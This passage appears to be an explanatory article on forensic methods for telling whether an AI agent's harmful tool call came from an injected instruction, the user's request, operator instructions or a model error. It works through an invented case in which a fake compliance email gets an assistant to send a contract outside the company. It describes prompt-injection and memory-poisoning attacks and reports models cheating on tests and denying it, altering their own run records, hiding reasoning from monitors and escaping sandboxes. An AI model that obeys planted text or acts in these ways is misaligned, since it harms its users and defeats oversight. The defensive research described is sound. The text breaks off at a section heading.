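# Was an AI agent's action caused by injected instructions or by its user's request? Methods for finding out

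## The question an investigator has to answer

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, to carry out a task for its user. It calls a tool, reads the result, and calls another until the task is finished. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in this outside material, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

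When an agent does something unexpected, an investigator has to find out whether the cause was planted text, the user's request, the standing instructions of the operator (the company or person who set the agent up), or a mistake by the model. The repair depends on the cause. After an injection, somebody has to find the planted text and undo whatever access the attacker gained, while a badly worded standing instruction only needs an edit. Researchers built most of the relevant methods to block attacks as they happen, which is easier in one respect, because a defense can stop a bad action even if it misidentifies the cause.

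### How an agent arrives at a tool call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense against injection, describes the agent's loop formally. At step *t* the model receives a context H_t = (T_u, A_1…A_{t−1}, O_1…O_{t−1}), where T_u is the user's task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions, and the O's are observations, meaning everything the tools have returned so far. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on H_t. An action can include text, often reasoning, and one or more tool calls. Each call names a function, such as one that sends email, and fills in its arguments, such as the address and the attachment. The software around the model executes the calls and appends the results to the context, and the next step begins. The loop stops when the model produces no further tool call.

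Two features of this arrangement make attribution hard. First, any part of the context (a *context span*) can in principle affect the next call, and nothing in the output marks which span did. Second, the action is sampled from a distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to the point where they first read an injection, then let them continue from there several times. When the models reasoned in writing before acting, two runs from the same starting point agreed on whether to obey the injection in only 65 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task.

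Developers try to keep the user's words separate from everyone else's. Markers in the context label each stretch of text by role, such as system, user or tool output. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, developer messages over user messages, and all of these over tool output. In its guidance for Claude models, Anthropic tells them to treat instructions found in tool results, documents and emails as information, not commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and decide what to do based on what its user and operator want.

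But these are trained habits. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. It receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one continuous stream. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, so a model can internally treat a passage in a user's style as user text even when it is labeled as tool output. Instructions in a stranger's email can therefore compete with the user's request for influence over what the agent does.

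### The running case

This invented case is loosely based on an example that He and colleagues use. A user types into an email assistant, "Summarize today's unread mail and draft a reply to each message." The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, which returns four emails.

- E1 is from a colleague who wants to move a meeting.
- E2 is a supplier's question about a delivery date.
- E3 presents itself as a compliance notice. An audit is under way, and it requires forwarding the current client contract to an address outside the company.
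- E4 is an invitation to lunch.

The assistant's next tool call emails the outside address and attaches the contract from the user's document folder. The assistant then writes the summary and the four drafts, all of which are fine. The user finds the sent message the next morning.

E3 does not contain "ignore your previous instructions" or anything else that looks like an attack, which is realistic. He et al. show a planted text in the same bureaucratic style about an "audit framework" that required sending a company's Slack messages to an outside site. The text got past a detector that did well on cruder attacks.

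*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts an investigation from this position, with an anomalous tool call, a log, and no agreed explanation. In the running case, the anomalous call is the send. If E3 is an injection, it is the source of that call, and the injection point is where the mail-reading tool returned E3's text in the log.

E3 is the obvious explanation, but the facts allow others. The operator's standing instructions may tell the assistant to cooperate with auditors and send them contracts on request. Or the assistant may have confused drafting a reply with sending one. Asking the assistant why it acted will not help much because, as He and colleagues warn, a model already steered by an injection can produce a plausible justification afterwards.

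### Four facts that are easy to run together

An investigator may have established that injected text was present in the context, that the model registered it, that it influenced the action, or that the action would not have happened without it. These are different findings, and it matters which one the investigator has established.

A complete log can settle whether injected text was present. If the agent read the text, there was *exposure*, but agents often don't act on injected text they have read. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 recent models in simulated apps with several kinds of planted trouble, including injected text. In runs with every kind of trouble present, the injected text reached the agent 56 percent of the time. When it did, the agent carried out the planted instruction 19.5 percent of the time. Finding E3 in the log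 therefore makes it a possible cause of the action but does little to show that it was the actual cause.

A model registers injected text when its internal state or written reasoning reflects the injection's presence. This does not establish that the injection caused the model's action. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes classifiers that predict exposure from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and cautions that a high score does not reveal what the underlying features represent. According to *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), a model whose activations encode the exposure may still follow the injection.

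An agent's written reasoning is no more reliable as evidence of what caused its action. In the simulated banking situations where outcomes varied from run to run, Jia and colleagues found that the reasoning discussed the injection in most runs where the agent obeyed it, but also in nearly half of those where the agent resisted. In one run, the first half of the reasoning mentioned neither a password nor the planted text, only that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. The agent still changed the account password as the injection demanded, both in that run and in all four fresh continuations from the halfway point.

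Text influenced an action if it made the action more likely than it would otherwise have been. The log alone rarely shows this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, describes a log in which an agent retrieves a web page and later sends an email. The log doesn't show whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

Saying that an action depended on a text means it would not have happened without the text, which is a stronger claim than saying the text influenced it. Suppose an investigator can run the assistant 100 times from the moment just before the send. With E3 in the context, the assistant sends the contract 60 times, and without E3 it never does. E3 then influenced the action, and the action depended on E3. Now suppose the assistant still sends the contract 40 times without E3, because the operator wrote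 a loose instruction about sharing documents with outside reviewers. E3 still has influence, since it raises the count from 40 to 60. But about 40 of every 60 sends would have happened anyway (assuming E3 never deters the assistant from sending), and nobody can tell from the counts whether the send in the log is one of them.

### The possible verdicts

An investigation of a single tool call can end in one of four ways:

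- The user's or operator's instructions support the action.
- An injection caused it.
- Something else caused it, such as a model error.
- The evidence leaves the cause undetermined.

He and colleagues use only two categories. A call is *intent-supported* if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened in the run so far. It is *observation-driven* if producing it required more influence from the tool outputs than the task warrants. To sort calls, AttriGuard reruns the agent on a toned-down version of what it read, then blocks the calls that do not recur. Tool outputs influence nearly everything a useful agent does, so measuring influence is not enough to separate the categories. The distinction also depends on how much influence the task permits.

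Two categories are enough for a guard, but an investigator needs a third for actions that neither the user nor an attacker asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates two ways an assistant can end up pursuing the wrong goal. The assistant can misunderstand the task, as when a user asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files, or a third party can mislead it, for instance through malicious instructions hidden in a website.

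Agents sometimes go astray without an attacker's help. Lia and Dipta ran a *clean twin* of every task, with nothing planted, and in 1.5 percent of those runs the agent still did something irreversible outside the scope of the task. When they planted injected text and no other trouble, the figure was 5.9 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that roughly a quarter of the stray actions in the injected runs would have occurred without the injection. An investigator who blamed the planted text whenever it appeared in the log would be wrong about that quarter.

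In the same experiments, Lia and Dipta also planted requests from people in the user's own life, a friend or a contact who wanted the task changed but had no authority to change it. Agents obeyed these requests in 46.2 percent of the runs where they arrived, more than twice the rate for injected text. It isn't obvious whether such requests count as injections. Suppose E3 came from an overeager but honest colleague in compliance. The email could affect the assistant in exactly the same way, and every test on the model would give the same result. To find out whether someone planted the text to misdirect the agent, the investigator has to look into the sender, for example by checking where the email came from and who controls the outside address.

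Sometimes the evidence will support only a verdict of undetermined. The log may be incomplete, or the agent's behavior may vary too much between runs for reruns to settle the question. The operator's instructions and E3 may also have both pushed toward the same send. If the operator authorized sending that contract to that address, the action has support regardless of what E3 contributed. If the operator's wording covers auditors in general and E3 supplied the address, the investigator has to split the question, because the instructions support a send but the recipient came from an email of unknown standing.

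He and colleagues divide attacks in a related way. Some attacks add a tool call that the task never needed, while others keep the same calls but alter an argument, such as the account number in a payment the user requested. An investigator who asks only whether the user wanted the call would correctly answer yes in the second case and miss the theft.

### Delegation

Users often want outside content to determine part of what an agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and expects the file to supply the payee and the amount. Giving outside content permission to settle part of a task is *delegation*, and requests vary widely in how much they delegate.

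The request "do the to-do list in this file" is an extreme case, because the user has handed the choice of actions to whoever can edit the file. If an attacker adds an item and the agent carries it out, the file has completely determined the action, yet the agent has done what its user told it to do. The outcome may be terrible, but the fault lies in the delegation (or in leaving the file open to strangers), so the first verdict on the list fits better than the second. He and colleagues treat such cases as outside the scope of their defense. Before testing, they removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 pairings of a user task with an attack, which included both these cases and attacks that involve no tool call. That is a reasonable choice for a defense, but it means their results don't cover the cases where cause and permission are hardest to distinguish.

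"Email Alice if the page is in English, otherwise Bob" delegates much less. The page determines only which of the two people gets the email. Replacing an English page with a French one changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, so by any causal test the page caused the email to go to Bob, and there is nothing wrong with that. If the email goes to Carol because of an instruction on the page, the page has determined something the user didn't delegate to it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) states the underlying principle that a web page's author has authority over its content but no authority to redefine the user's task.

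In the running case, the user asked for a summary and some drafts, and the emails can properly determine what goes into both. If the summary reports that someone wants the contract for an audit, E3 has influenced it as the user intended. A draft reply promising to look into the matter would also be acceptable. But the user did not delegate any decision about sending messages or about which files leave the company. So if E3 caused the send, and the operator's instructions don't cover it, E3 did so without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

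A causal test could give the same strong result for all three requests, because removing the to-do list, the page, or E3 makes the action disappear or change. It would also give a strong result for the user's own request in the running case, because the assistant would never have opened the mailbox without it. Showing that a document influenced an action is therefore not enough to show hijacking. Following an instruction in a document can even be right, and AgentDyn, a test set that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to evaluate a guard model, deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties. To conclude that there was an injection, an investigator has to establish that the text produced the action, which tests on the agent can show, and that nobody with authority had allowed the agent to follow the text on that matter, which requires a close reading of the request and the operator's instructions.

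### Test sets and measures

Much of the evidence on attribution methods comes from a small number of test sets. AgentDojo runs an agent through simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks with injections placed in what it reads, then checks the final state of the environment to see whether the attacker's goal came about. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 task-and-attack combinations. InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, making 1,054 cases, and looks at what the agent does right after reading a tool output that contains the planted instruction. LLMail-Inject (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the running case. It collected 208,095 distinct attack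 prompts from 839 people who competed to trick a simulated email assistant, knowing which defenses it used.

All three make attribution easier than in real life, because the experimenters know what they planted and mostly choose attacker goals that the user's task would never produce. If money goes to the attacker's bank account, for example, the injection caused the transfer. This method fails when the attacker's goal overlaps with the user's request. Jia and colleagues had to exclude 19 travel-booking situations from their main analysis because the attacker's goal required no harmful call or the attacker's target also appeared in the user's request.

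The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempted injections after which the agent carries out the attacker's task. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and as a success. In LLMail-Inject, about 29,000 of the distinct prompts triggered the forbidden tool call, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defense in place, so the rate is near 14 percent or near 1.4 percent depending on whether success requires evading the defense. Zhan and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent's output was unusable. Lia and Dipta's rate for injected text is 10.2 percent over all runs, and nearly double that over the runs in which the agent read the text. None of these rates can show what caused a single incident, because a model that obeys one injection in five may or may not have obeyed E3.

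Detectors have a different measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector scores three attacks at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless cases at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

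A high AUROC can mislead an investigator, depending on which pairs of runs it compares. Jia and colleagues compare runs that obeyed an injection with runs that resisted it. Most of these pairs come from different situations, some far riskier than others, so a detector can do very well by recognizing risky situations. When both runs start from the same situation, a detector that reads only the context must give them the same score, and its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. For one small model acting without written reasoning, Jia and colleagues estimate that the best context-only detector would have an overall AUROC of about 0.99, even though it could only guess which of two runs from the same inbox had sent the contract.

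## Preserving the record and tracing the action back through it

An investigator can remove E3 from the context and rerun the assistant only if someone saved the context. The first step is therefore to secure the record, and the second is to find out how far the record alone can explain the action.

### What to keep

For every step of the run, the record should hold:

- The full context, word for word, with the operator's standing instructions and the role markers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) counts the complete inputs to the model among the things an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident.
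- The raw tool outputs, as the tools returned them. An attacker can edit a web page after the fact, so the copy in the log may be the only one left.
- The model's written reasoning, in full.
- The arguments of each tool call, which in the running case include the outside address and the attached contract.
- The exact model version. A model's public name can point to a different model a month later. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, therefore recorded exact digests, a kind of fingerprint, for the models in the experiments.
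- The sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. A rerun at a different temperature draws from a different distribution.

An agent's actions depend on its model, but also on filters, parsing code and sometimes a second model that checks the first. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends a log for each component so that an investigator can tell what each contributed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on the agent's decisions. That influence is hard to record because it is what the investigation is trying to establish. A developer can log what the agent wrote about it, but the agent may be wrong.

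A summary of the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for the original. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of a Claude model during a security test, and the model attacked a real open-source project. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a second model summarized the first one's reasoning, but at one point it apparently wrote a refusal instead because of the content. Anyone with only the summaries would be missing some of the reasoning from the middle of the attack.

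It also matters who writes the log. *Janus* (2026), which proposes a safer design for agents that handle payments, points out that a log written by the agent's own process can omit or misreport an action if the process crashed between acting and logging, or if an injection took the process over. It recommends recording each decision before the action happens, in a form that outsiders can check. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring, notes that OpenAI has caught agents trying to alter their own run records.

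The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow for automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes, it does not specify what the log of an agent's session should look like.

Which tests an investigator can run depends on access as well as on the record.

| Access | Methods it opens up |
|---|---|
| Saved logs only | Searching for copied details, tracing the chain of tool calls, looking for tool-call signatures, reading the written reasoning |
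| Logs and the application's source code | Finding the function call that let the text in |
| The ability to run the agent again | Counterfactual reruns |
| The probabilities the model gives to each piece of its output | Leave-one-out attribution on the agent's own model |
| The model's weights | Reading attention and internal activations |

Someone who has only the logs can still compute leave-one-out scores by using a smaller open model as a proxy for the agent's model. They then have to argue that the two models would respond to the same text in the same way.

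### Searching for copied details

The easiest test is a text search. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes an audit for cases such as an unexplained bank transfer. The audit checks whether a value from the tool call, such as the destination account, appears in the user's request. It then lists the earlier outside records that contain the value and checks which ones the agent cited.

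In the running case, suppose the outside address appears only in E3 before the send. The assistant almost certainly got it from there, since it is unlikely to have invented the same address by chance. But the search doesn't explain why the assistant decided to send anything. It could have taken the address from E3 while following an operator's instruction to cooperate with auditors.

### Tracing the decision with AgentTracer

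Yao and colleagues built AgentTracer to recover the decision as well as the data. It requires a log of the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results, and they assume that the attacker could not alter this log.

The method starts from the anomalous call and extracts the stretch of log between that call and the nearest preceding user request. If several calls in the history match the description of the incident, it tries the newest first and works backward until one yields a complete attack chain. An investigator who knows which call caused the damage should specify it, because each extra candidate is another chance of identifying a false attack chain.

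Next, AgentTracer turns this stretch of log into a graph. The user's request is the entry node. Every object that a successful tool call brings in or creates also becomes a node, with a special label if it came from outside. To connect the nodes, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and extracts a triple (S, A, T) for each decision, where S is what the agent relied on, A is the operation it intended, and T is what it expected to result. AgentTracer matches each triple to a tool call that succeeded, then draws an edge from each item in S to each item in T.

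In the running case, the mail-reading call adds four outside nodes, E1 to E4. Suppose the assistant wrote just before the send, "The compliance notice requires the current contract, so I will forward it." The triple is then ({E3}, send, {sent message}), and an edge runs from E3 to the sent message. If the assistant had written only "Forwarding the contract now," little would tie the send to E3 in particular, because all four emails arrived in the same tool output.

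AgentTracer relies on the agent's reasoning because some harmful calls carry no data linking them to their source. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. Text hidden on the release page gets the agent to register an attacker's access key and, later, to clear its working memory. The memory-clearing call has no arguments, so it contains nothing copied from the web page that could link the two. The agent's reasoning can supply the link, and a trace that starts from the cleared memory can then uncover the key, which urgently needs to be revoked.

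The third stage determines what the user authorized. A language model splits the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending something. A knowledge base then adds steps the user left unstated, since sending a file, for instance, may require finding and reading it first. If the request involves delegation, the authorized scope widens only as far as the user's words allow. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the text of the bill cannot add new tasks.

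AgentTracer then checks every decision against every authorized step in three ways. The action check tests whether the operation is the step's main operation or a permitted supporting one. The target check tests whether it involves the right files, people or accounts, and the constraint check covers amounts, conditions and required confirmations. Suppose a user wants a payroll summary sent to an auditor if the total exceeds $1 million. Sending the summary to someone else fails the target check, and sending it when the total is $800,000 fails the constraint check. A call that fails any check does not fit that step, and AgentTracer treats a call that fits none of the steps as drift from the user's intent.

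The running case has two authorized steps, summarizing the mail and drafting replies. Reading the mailbox supports both steps. Sending a contract isn't part of either, so it fails the action check and counts as drift.

Finally, AgentTracer starts at the object that the anomalous call produced and follows drift edges backward until none remain. One drift edge leads from the sent message back to E3. The trace stops there because the call that brought in E3 was legitimate. Since E3 came from outside, AgentTracer reports an injection and identifies both its source, E3, and the injection point.

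There are two grounds for not calling an event an injection: the anomalous call was within what the user had authorized after all, or the trail of drift ends at something that did not come from outside, which points to a misunderstanding or an execution error. AgentTracer does not attribute the event to injection if no matching call in the history leads back to an outside source.

This procedure could give the wrong answer under two of the alternative explanations for the running case. First, the scope comes from the user's request, so if the operator had told the assistant to send contracts to auditors, the send would still count as drift unless the investigator added the operator's instructions. Second, the rule about outside sources is too loose. Suppose the assistant had confused drafting with sending and mailed its reply to E2, the supplier's harmless question about a delivery date.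 The send is drift and the edge leads back to E2, which came from outside, so under the published rule the supplier counts as the source of an injection. The trace correctly identifies the email the assistant was answering, but someone still has to read that email to see whether it contains an instruction.

### How well AgentTracer worked

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 300 logs from each of two datasets, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They hid the logs among five months of ordinary agent records containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. An attack chain averaged about three calls, so the harmless calls outnumbered it by roughly 3,000 to one. AgentTracer classified 97.34 percent of the attacks as injections and identified the correct log line as the injection point in 94.17 percent.

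They also measured how well AgentTracer recovered the chain of malicious calls. Coverage is the share of the attacker's calls that the trace recovers, and precision is the share of recovered calls that belong to the attack. If an attack has four calls and a trace returns three of them plus two harmless ones, coverage is 3/4 (75 percent) and precision is 3/5 (60 percent). AgentTracer averaged 90.25 percent coverage and 93.56 percent precision.

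The task was easier than it sounds from the 3,000-to-one ratio, because AgentTracer starts with a known event and, once it has found the matching call, examines only the log back to the previous user request. The harder part is the short stretch where the user's task and the attacker's are mixed together, and both the graph and the authorization scope helped there. In a separate test on 100 attacks, accuracy on the injection point fell from 91 to 74 percent when Yao and colleagues linked calls only by their order in time, and to 64 percent when they replaced the structured scope with a language model's direct judgment.

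AgentTracer was compared with seven alternatives on another 100 attacks, and five of the alternatives appear below. ARGUS and NeuroTaint are counterfactual methods, which change parts of the context and check whether the event changes. AgentArmor follows explicit dependencies between calls, AuthGraph is another tracing method, and Codex is a general-purpose coding agent that only read the logs. All figures are percentages.

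| Method | Attacks recognized | Injection point found | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98 | 94 | 88 | 93 |
| AgentArmor | 99 | 76 | 94 | 54 |
| ARGUS | 95 | 70 | 80 | 67 |
| Codex | 93 | 70 | 46 | 51 |
| AuthGraph | 100 | 68 | 88 | 75 |
| NeuroTaint | 98 | 40 | 48 | 91 |

Nearly every method could detect an attack, but they differed widely in how well they found its source. AgentTracer's lead is large, though Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of its competitors from published descriptions, and a rebuilt method may do worse than the original.

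The comparison doesn't include attribution methods, which score how much each piece of text contributed to the action. Yao and colleagues argue that such a score might link a web page to the final harmful call but could not order the calls in between. That objection is fair for an attack with eight steps, but the running case has one harmful call, so an attribution score could be enough. They object to counterfactual methods for the familiar reason that removing a legitimate step can also make the event disappear.

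A larger gap in the evidence is that all of the attack logs came from successful injections. A program that always answered "injection" would have recognized all of them. An investigator needs to know how often AgentTracer reports an injection when there wasn't one, and these tests cannot show that.

How far AgentTracer's attributions to injection can be trusted depends on how often it mistakes model errors for injections. Suppose injections caused 50 of 100 anomalous calls and model errors caused the other 50. At its measured rate, AgentTracer would correctly attribute about 49 calls to injections. If it also attributed 5 of the model errors to injections, 49 of its 54 attributions to injection would be right, or 91 percent. If it attributed 25 of the errors to injections, only 49 of 74 would be right, or 66 percent.

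Yao and colleagues ran part of AgentTracer on 100 logs without any injection, checking 394 edges in the graphs against what the user had authorized. By their review, 25 were real deviations by the agent. Of the remaining 369, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 (3.52 percent) as drift. This is reassuring about the authorization check, but they did not run the backward trace on these logs. The 25 real deviations would have been a good test of whether AgentTracer can tell an agent's own mistake from an injection.

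The attack logs also leave out runs in which the agent read an injection, ignored it, and then made an unrelated mistake. Investigators will see such runs because agents ignore most of the injected text they read.

### Following data through several steps

Some methods trace information without examining the agent's reasons. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) propose one, CausalTrace, in *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*. In their example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to create a deploy token, a kind of password for the project, and send it to an attacker's address. The agent reads the issue, goes to the settings, opens the tokens page, creates the token, builds a web request and sends it.

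The intermediate steps of an attack may all look harmless, so CausalTrace examines how they connect. It builds a graph from the record of the run and marks the untrusted content and everything that content feeds into. It flags an attack when a path leads from untrusted content to a sensitive action that the user never requested. It then searches the graph in both directions to find the injection point and the rest of the path, and assesses whether the attack would have happened without the injection.

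Some links in such a path are stronger than others. An investigator can compare text to verify that the token passes from the step that creates it to the step that sends it, and that the attacker's address passes from the page to the web request. But the agent can open the settings without copying anything from the page, so that link rests on an inference about why the agent went there. An investigator can also use a graph drawn from the log to infer what would have happened without the injection, but the answer depends on the graph's accuracy. Running the agent again without the injection is a more direct test.

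In the running case, the graph would be short and would provide fairly strong evidence of injection. An address from a stranger's email and a file from the user's private folder end up in the same outgoing message, and the user had not asked the agent to send one.

### Finding the way in through the source code

Developers who know which document misled the agent may still not know what to fix. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool for finding the function call in an application's source code that first let the malicious content in.

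Their main example is GPT-Researcher, a program that researches a question and writes a report. A user complains that one report contains false information. The log rules out a model error and doctored web pages, leaving a poisoned file in the program's knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log records activities, such as starting the research or opening a web page, and doesn't identify the lines of code that carried them out. The code has 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted data. Clues from the log narrow these to 1,518, and checking those by hand would take hours.

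Origin first works out how the data returned by each of these calls could spread through the program's variables. It then sorts the program's functions into regions by their role in the agent, such as taking in requests, acting, recalling stored information or assembling prompts. Developers have to label some of the functions for this step, between 2.4 and 8.9 percent in the applications tested. The analyst can then ask whether data can flow from the recall region into a prompt and from there into an action. This query returns a much smaller graph, from which the analyst picks a likely start and end point and asks for the paths between them.

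Cai and colleagues tried this on eight incidents in five applications, and each time the analyst narrowed the candidates to the correct one. The first query alone removed 64 to 94 percent of the variables the analyst would otherwise have had to consider. Three existing code analyzers started with the correct entry point and only had to confirm it, but they succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

Eight incidents is a small sample, and Origin depends on the analyst having already formed the right suspicion from the log. Its paths also show only where data could have traveled, not whether it did during the incident. More importantly, Origin is for applications with a fixed workflow, where the code determines the order of the steps. When the model chooses the next tool, the analyst generally can't tell from the code which tool brought in the malicious text.

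The email assistant in the running case chooses its own steps, so it falls outside Origin's scope. If it were a fixed program that fetched mail, summarized it and wrote drafts, Origin might lead to the line that fetches the mail. The investigator would then need a log of what that line returned to get to E3. According to Cai and colleagues, the analyst can name the poisoned file if the log contains the entry-point call's data, and otherwise can at least tell the developers where to add logging.

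### When the text came from memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets malicious content into an agent's long-term memory, and the agent acts on it in a later session. In one incident that Cai and colleagues investigated, an attacker sent a chat message to an assistant called Quivr, which saved it in its chat history and later retrieved it during a conversation with someone else. An investigator who searched only the second conversation would miss the injection point.

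The order of the tool calls can help distinguish memory poisoning from an injection in the current session. An agent that has to get the attacker's address from memory must look it up before sending anything there. Leong examined 289 successful memory attacks from several experiments and found a lookup before the send in every one. An agent that has just read the address in an email needs no lookup. So if the agent can reach its memory only through logged tool calls, and the log has no lookup before the send, memory poisoning is an unlikely explanation. However, the 289 attacks came from only 87 different scenarios, and no single experiment was varied enough to rule out an exception rate of 10 percent.

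The presence of a lookup proves much less, because agents constantly consult their memory for good reasons. Across 13 models, between 24.7 and 57.6 percent of harmless sessions contained the same sequence. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, then even at the lowest of these rates, about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions would show the pattern. If all 100 attacks showed it too, only about 4 percent of the flagged sessions would be attacks. Leong has now withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter for attacks. Adding a check on the recipient did not solve the problem, since such a check by itself flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses in one test.

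The pattern also disappears when the software around the model automatically retrieves memories and inserts them into the prompt. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the lookup appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent had to call a memory tool, and in none of 141 when the software supplied the memory. An investigator with a log of only the agent's own tool calls could easily conclude that memory played no part. Logging these automatic retrievals as separate events solves this problem, and existing standards for recording agent activity allow it.

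### Written reasoning as evidence

AgentTracer builds its graph largely from what the agent wrote before acting, so its conclusions depend on whether that writing reflects how the agent actually decided. But *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught more misbehavior in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. Taylor (2026) calls written reasoning the most informative signal currently available in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI that draws on interviews with 25 experts.

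But a model's reasoning is less reliable for explaining misbehavior than for catching it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The setting resembles an injection in that text in the context changed what the model did, and the experimenters knew it had.

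If an agent behaved like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an investigator would learn very little from its silence about E3. When E3 caused the send, the agent's reasoning would fail to mention it 75 percent of the time. To make silence as informative as possible, we can assume the reasoning never mentions E3 when E3 wasn't the cause. If the odds that E3 was the cause start out even, silence then lowers the chance from 50 percent to 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or about 43 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from an older model answering test questions, so it won't carry over exactly to a current agent.

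Reasoning can also mislead by being persuasive. When the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them. Exame describes a recent security simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The monitor missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. This conflicts with the result in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and OpenAI has not explained why the monitor got worse. The reasoning may have given it a plausible excuse for each action.

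An analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warns that human reviewers also tend to go along with an agent's own account of what it did and why (reported in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, 2026). An investigator can guard against this by tracing the calls and the copied details, and writing down what they show, before reading the agent's explanation.

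Questioning the agent afterwards helps little. AISI ran five leading models through 475 security test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models acknowledged the cheating as wrongdoing less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning about the step where they cheated.

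Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), AISI's latest technical report, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. One measure is how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become a weaker basis for monitoring as models grow more capable.

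AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use. The result is still worrying for an investigator because an injection is a set of instructions. E3 could have ended with a line asking the assistant not to mention the notice.

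Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI tests in which some successful simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra consisted entirely of tool calls, with no written reasoning. With such a log, AgentTracer would have to rely on the order of the calls, a setup that cut its accuracy from 91 to 74 percent.

Records of actions also have limits. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

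AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when the misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. In the running case, the forwarded file is easy to spot in the log, but forwarding a file takes hardly any reasoning, so the assistant's written reasoning may contain little about why it did it. If the reasoning does mention E3, the investigator can test that email's influence by removing it from the context.

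## Removing parts of the context and measuring the effect

An investigator who suspects E3 can delete it from the saved context and measure how likely the recorded send is without it. The model processes the altered context followed by the original tool call, without generating anything new, and computes a probability for each token of that call. Comparing the call's probability with and without E3 is called *leave-one-out attribution*.

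### The score and CausalArmor's rule

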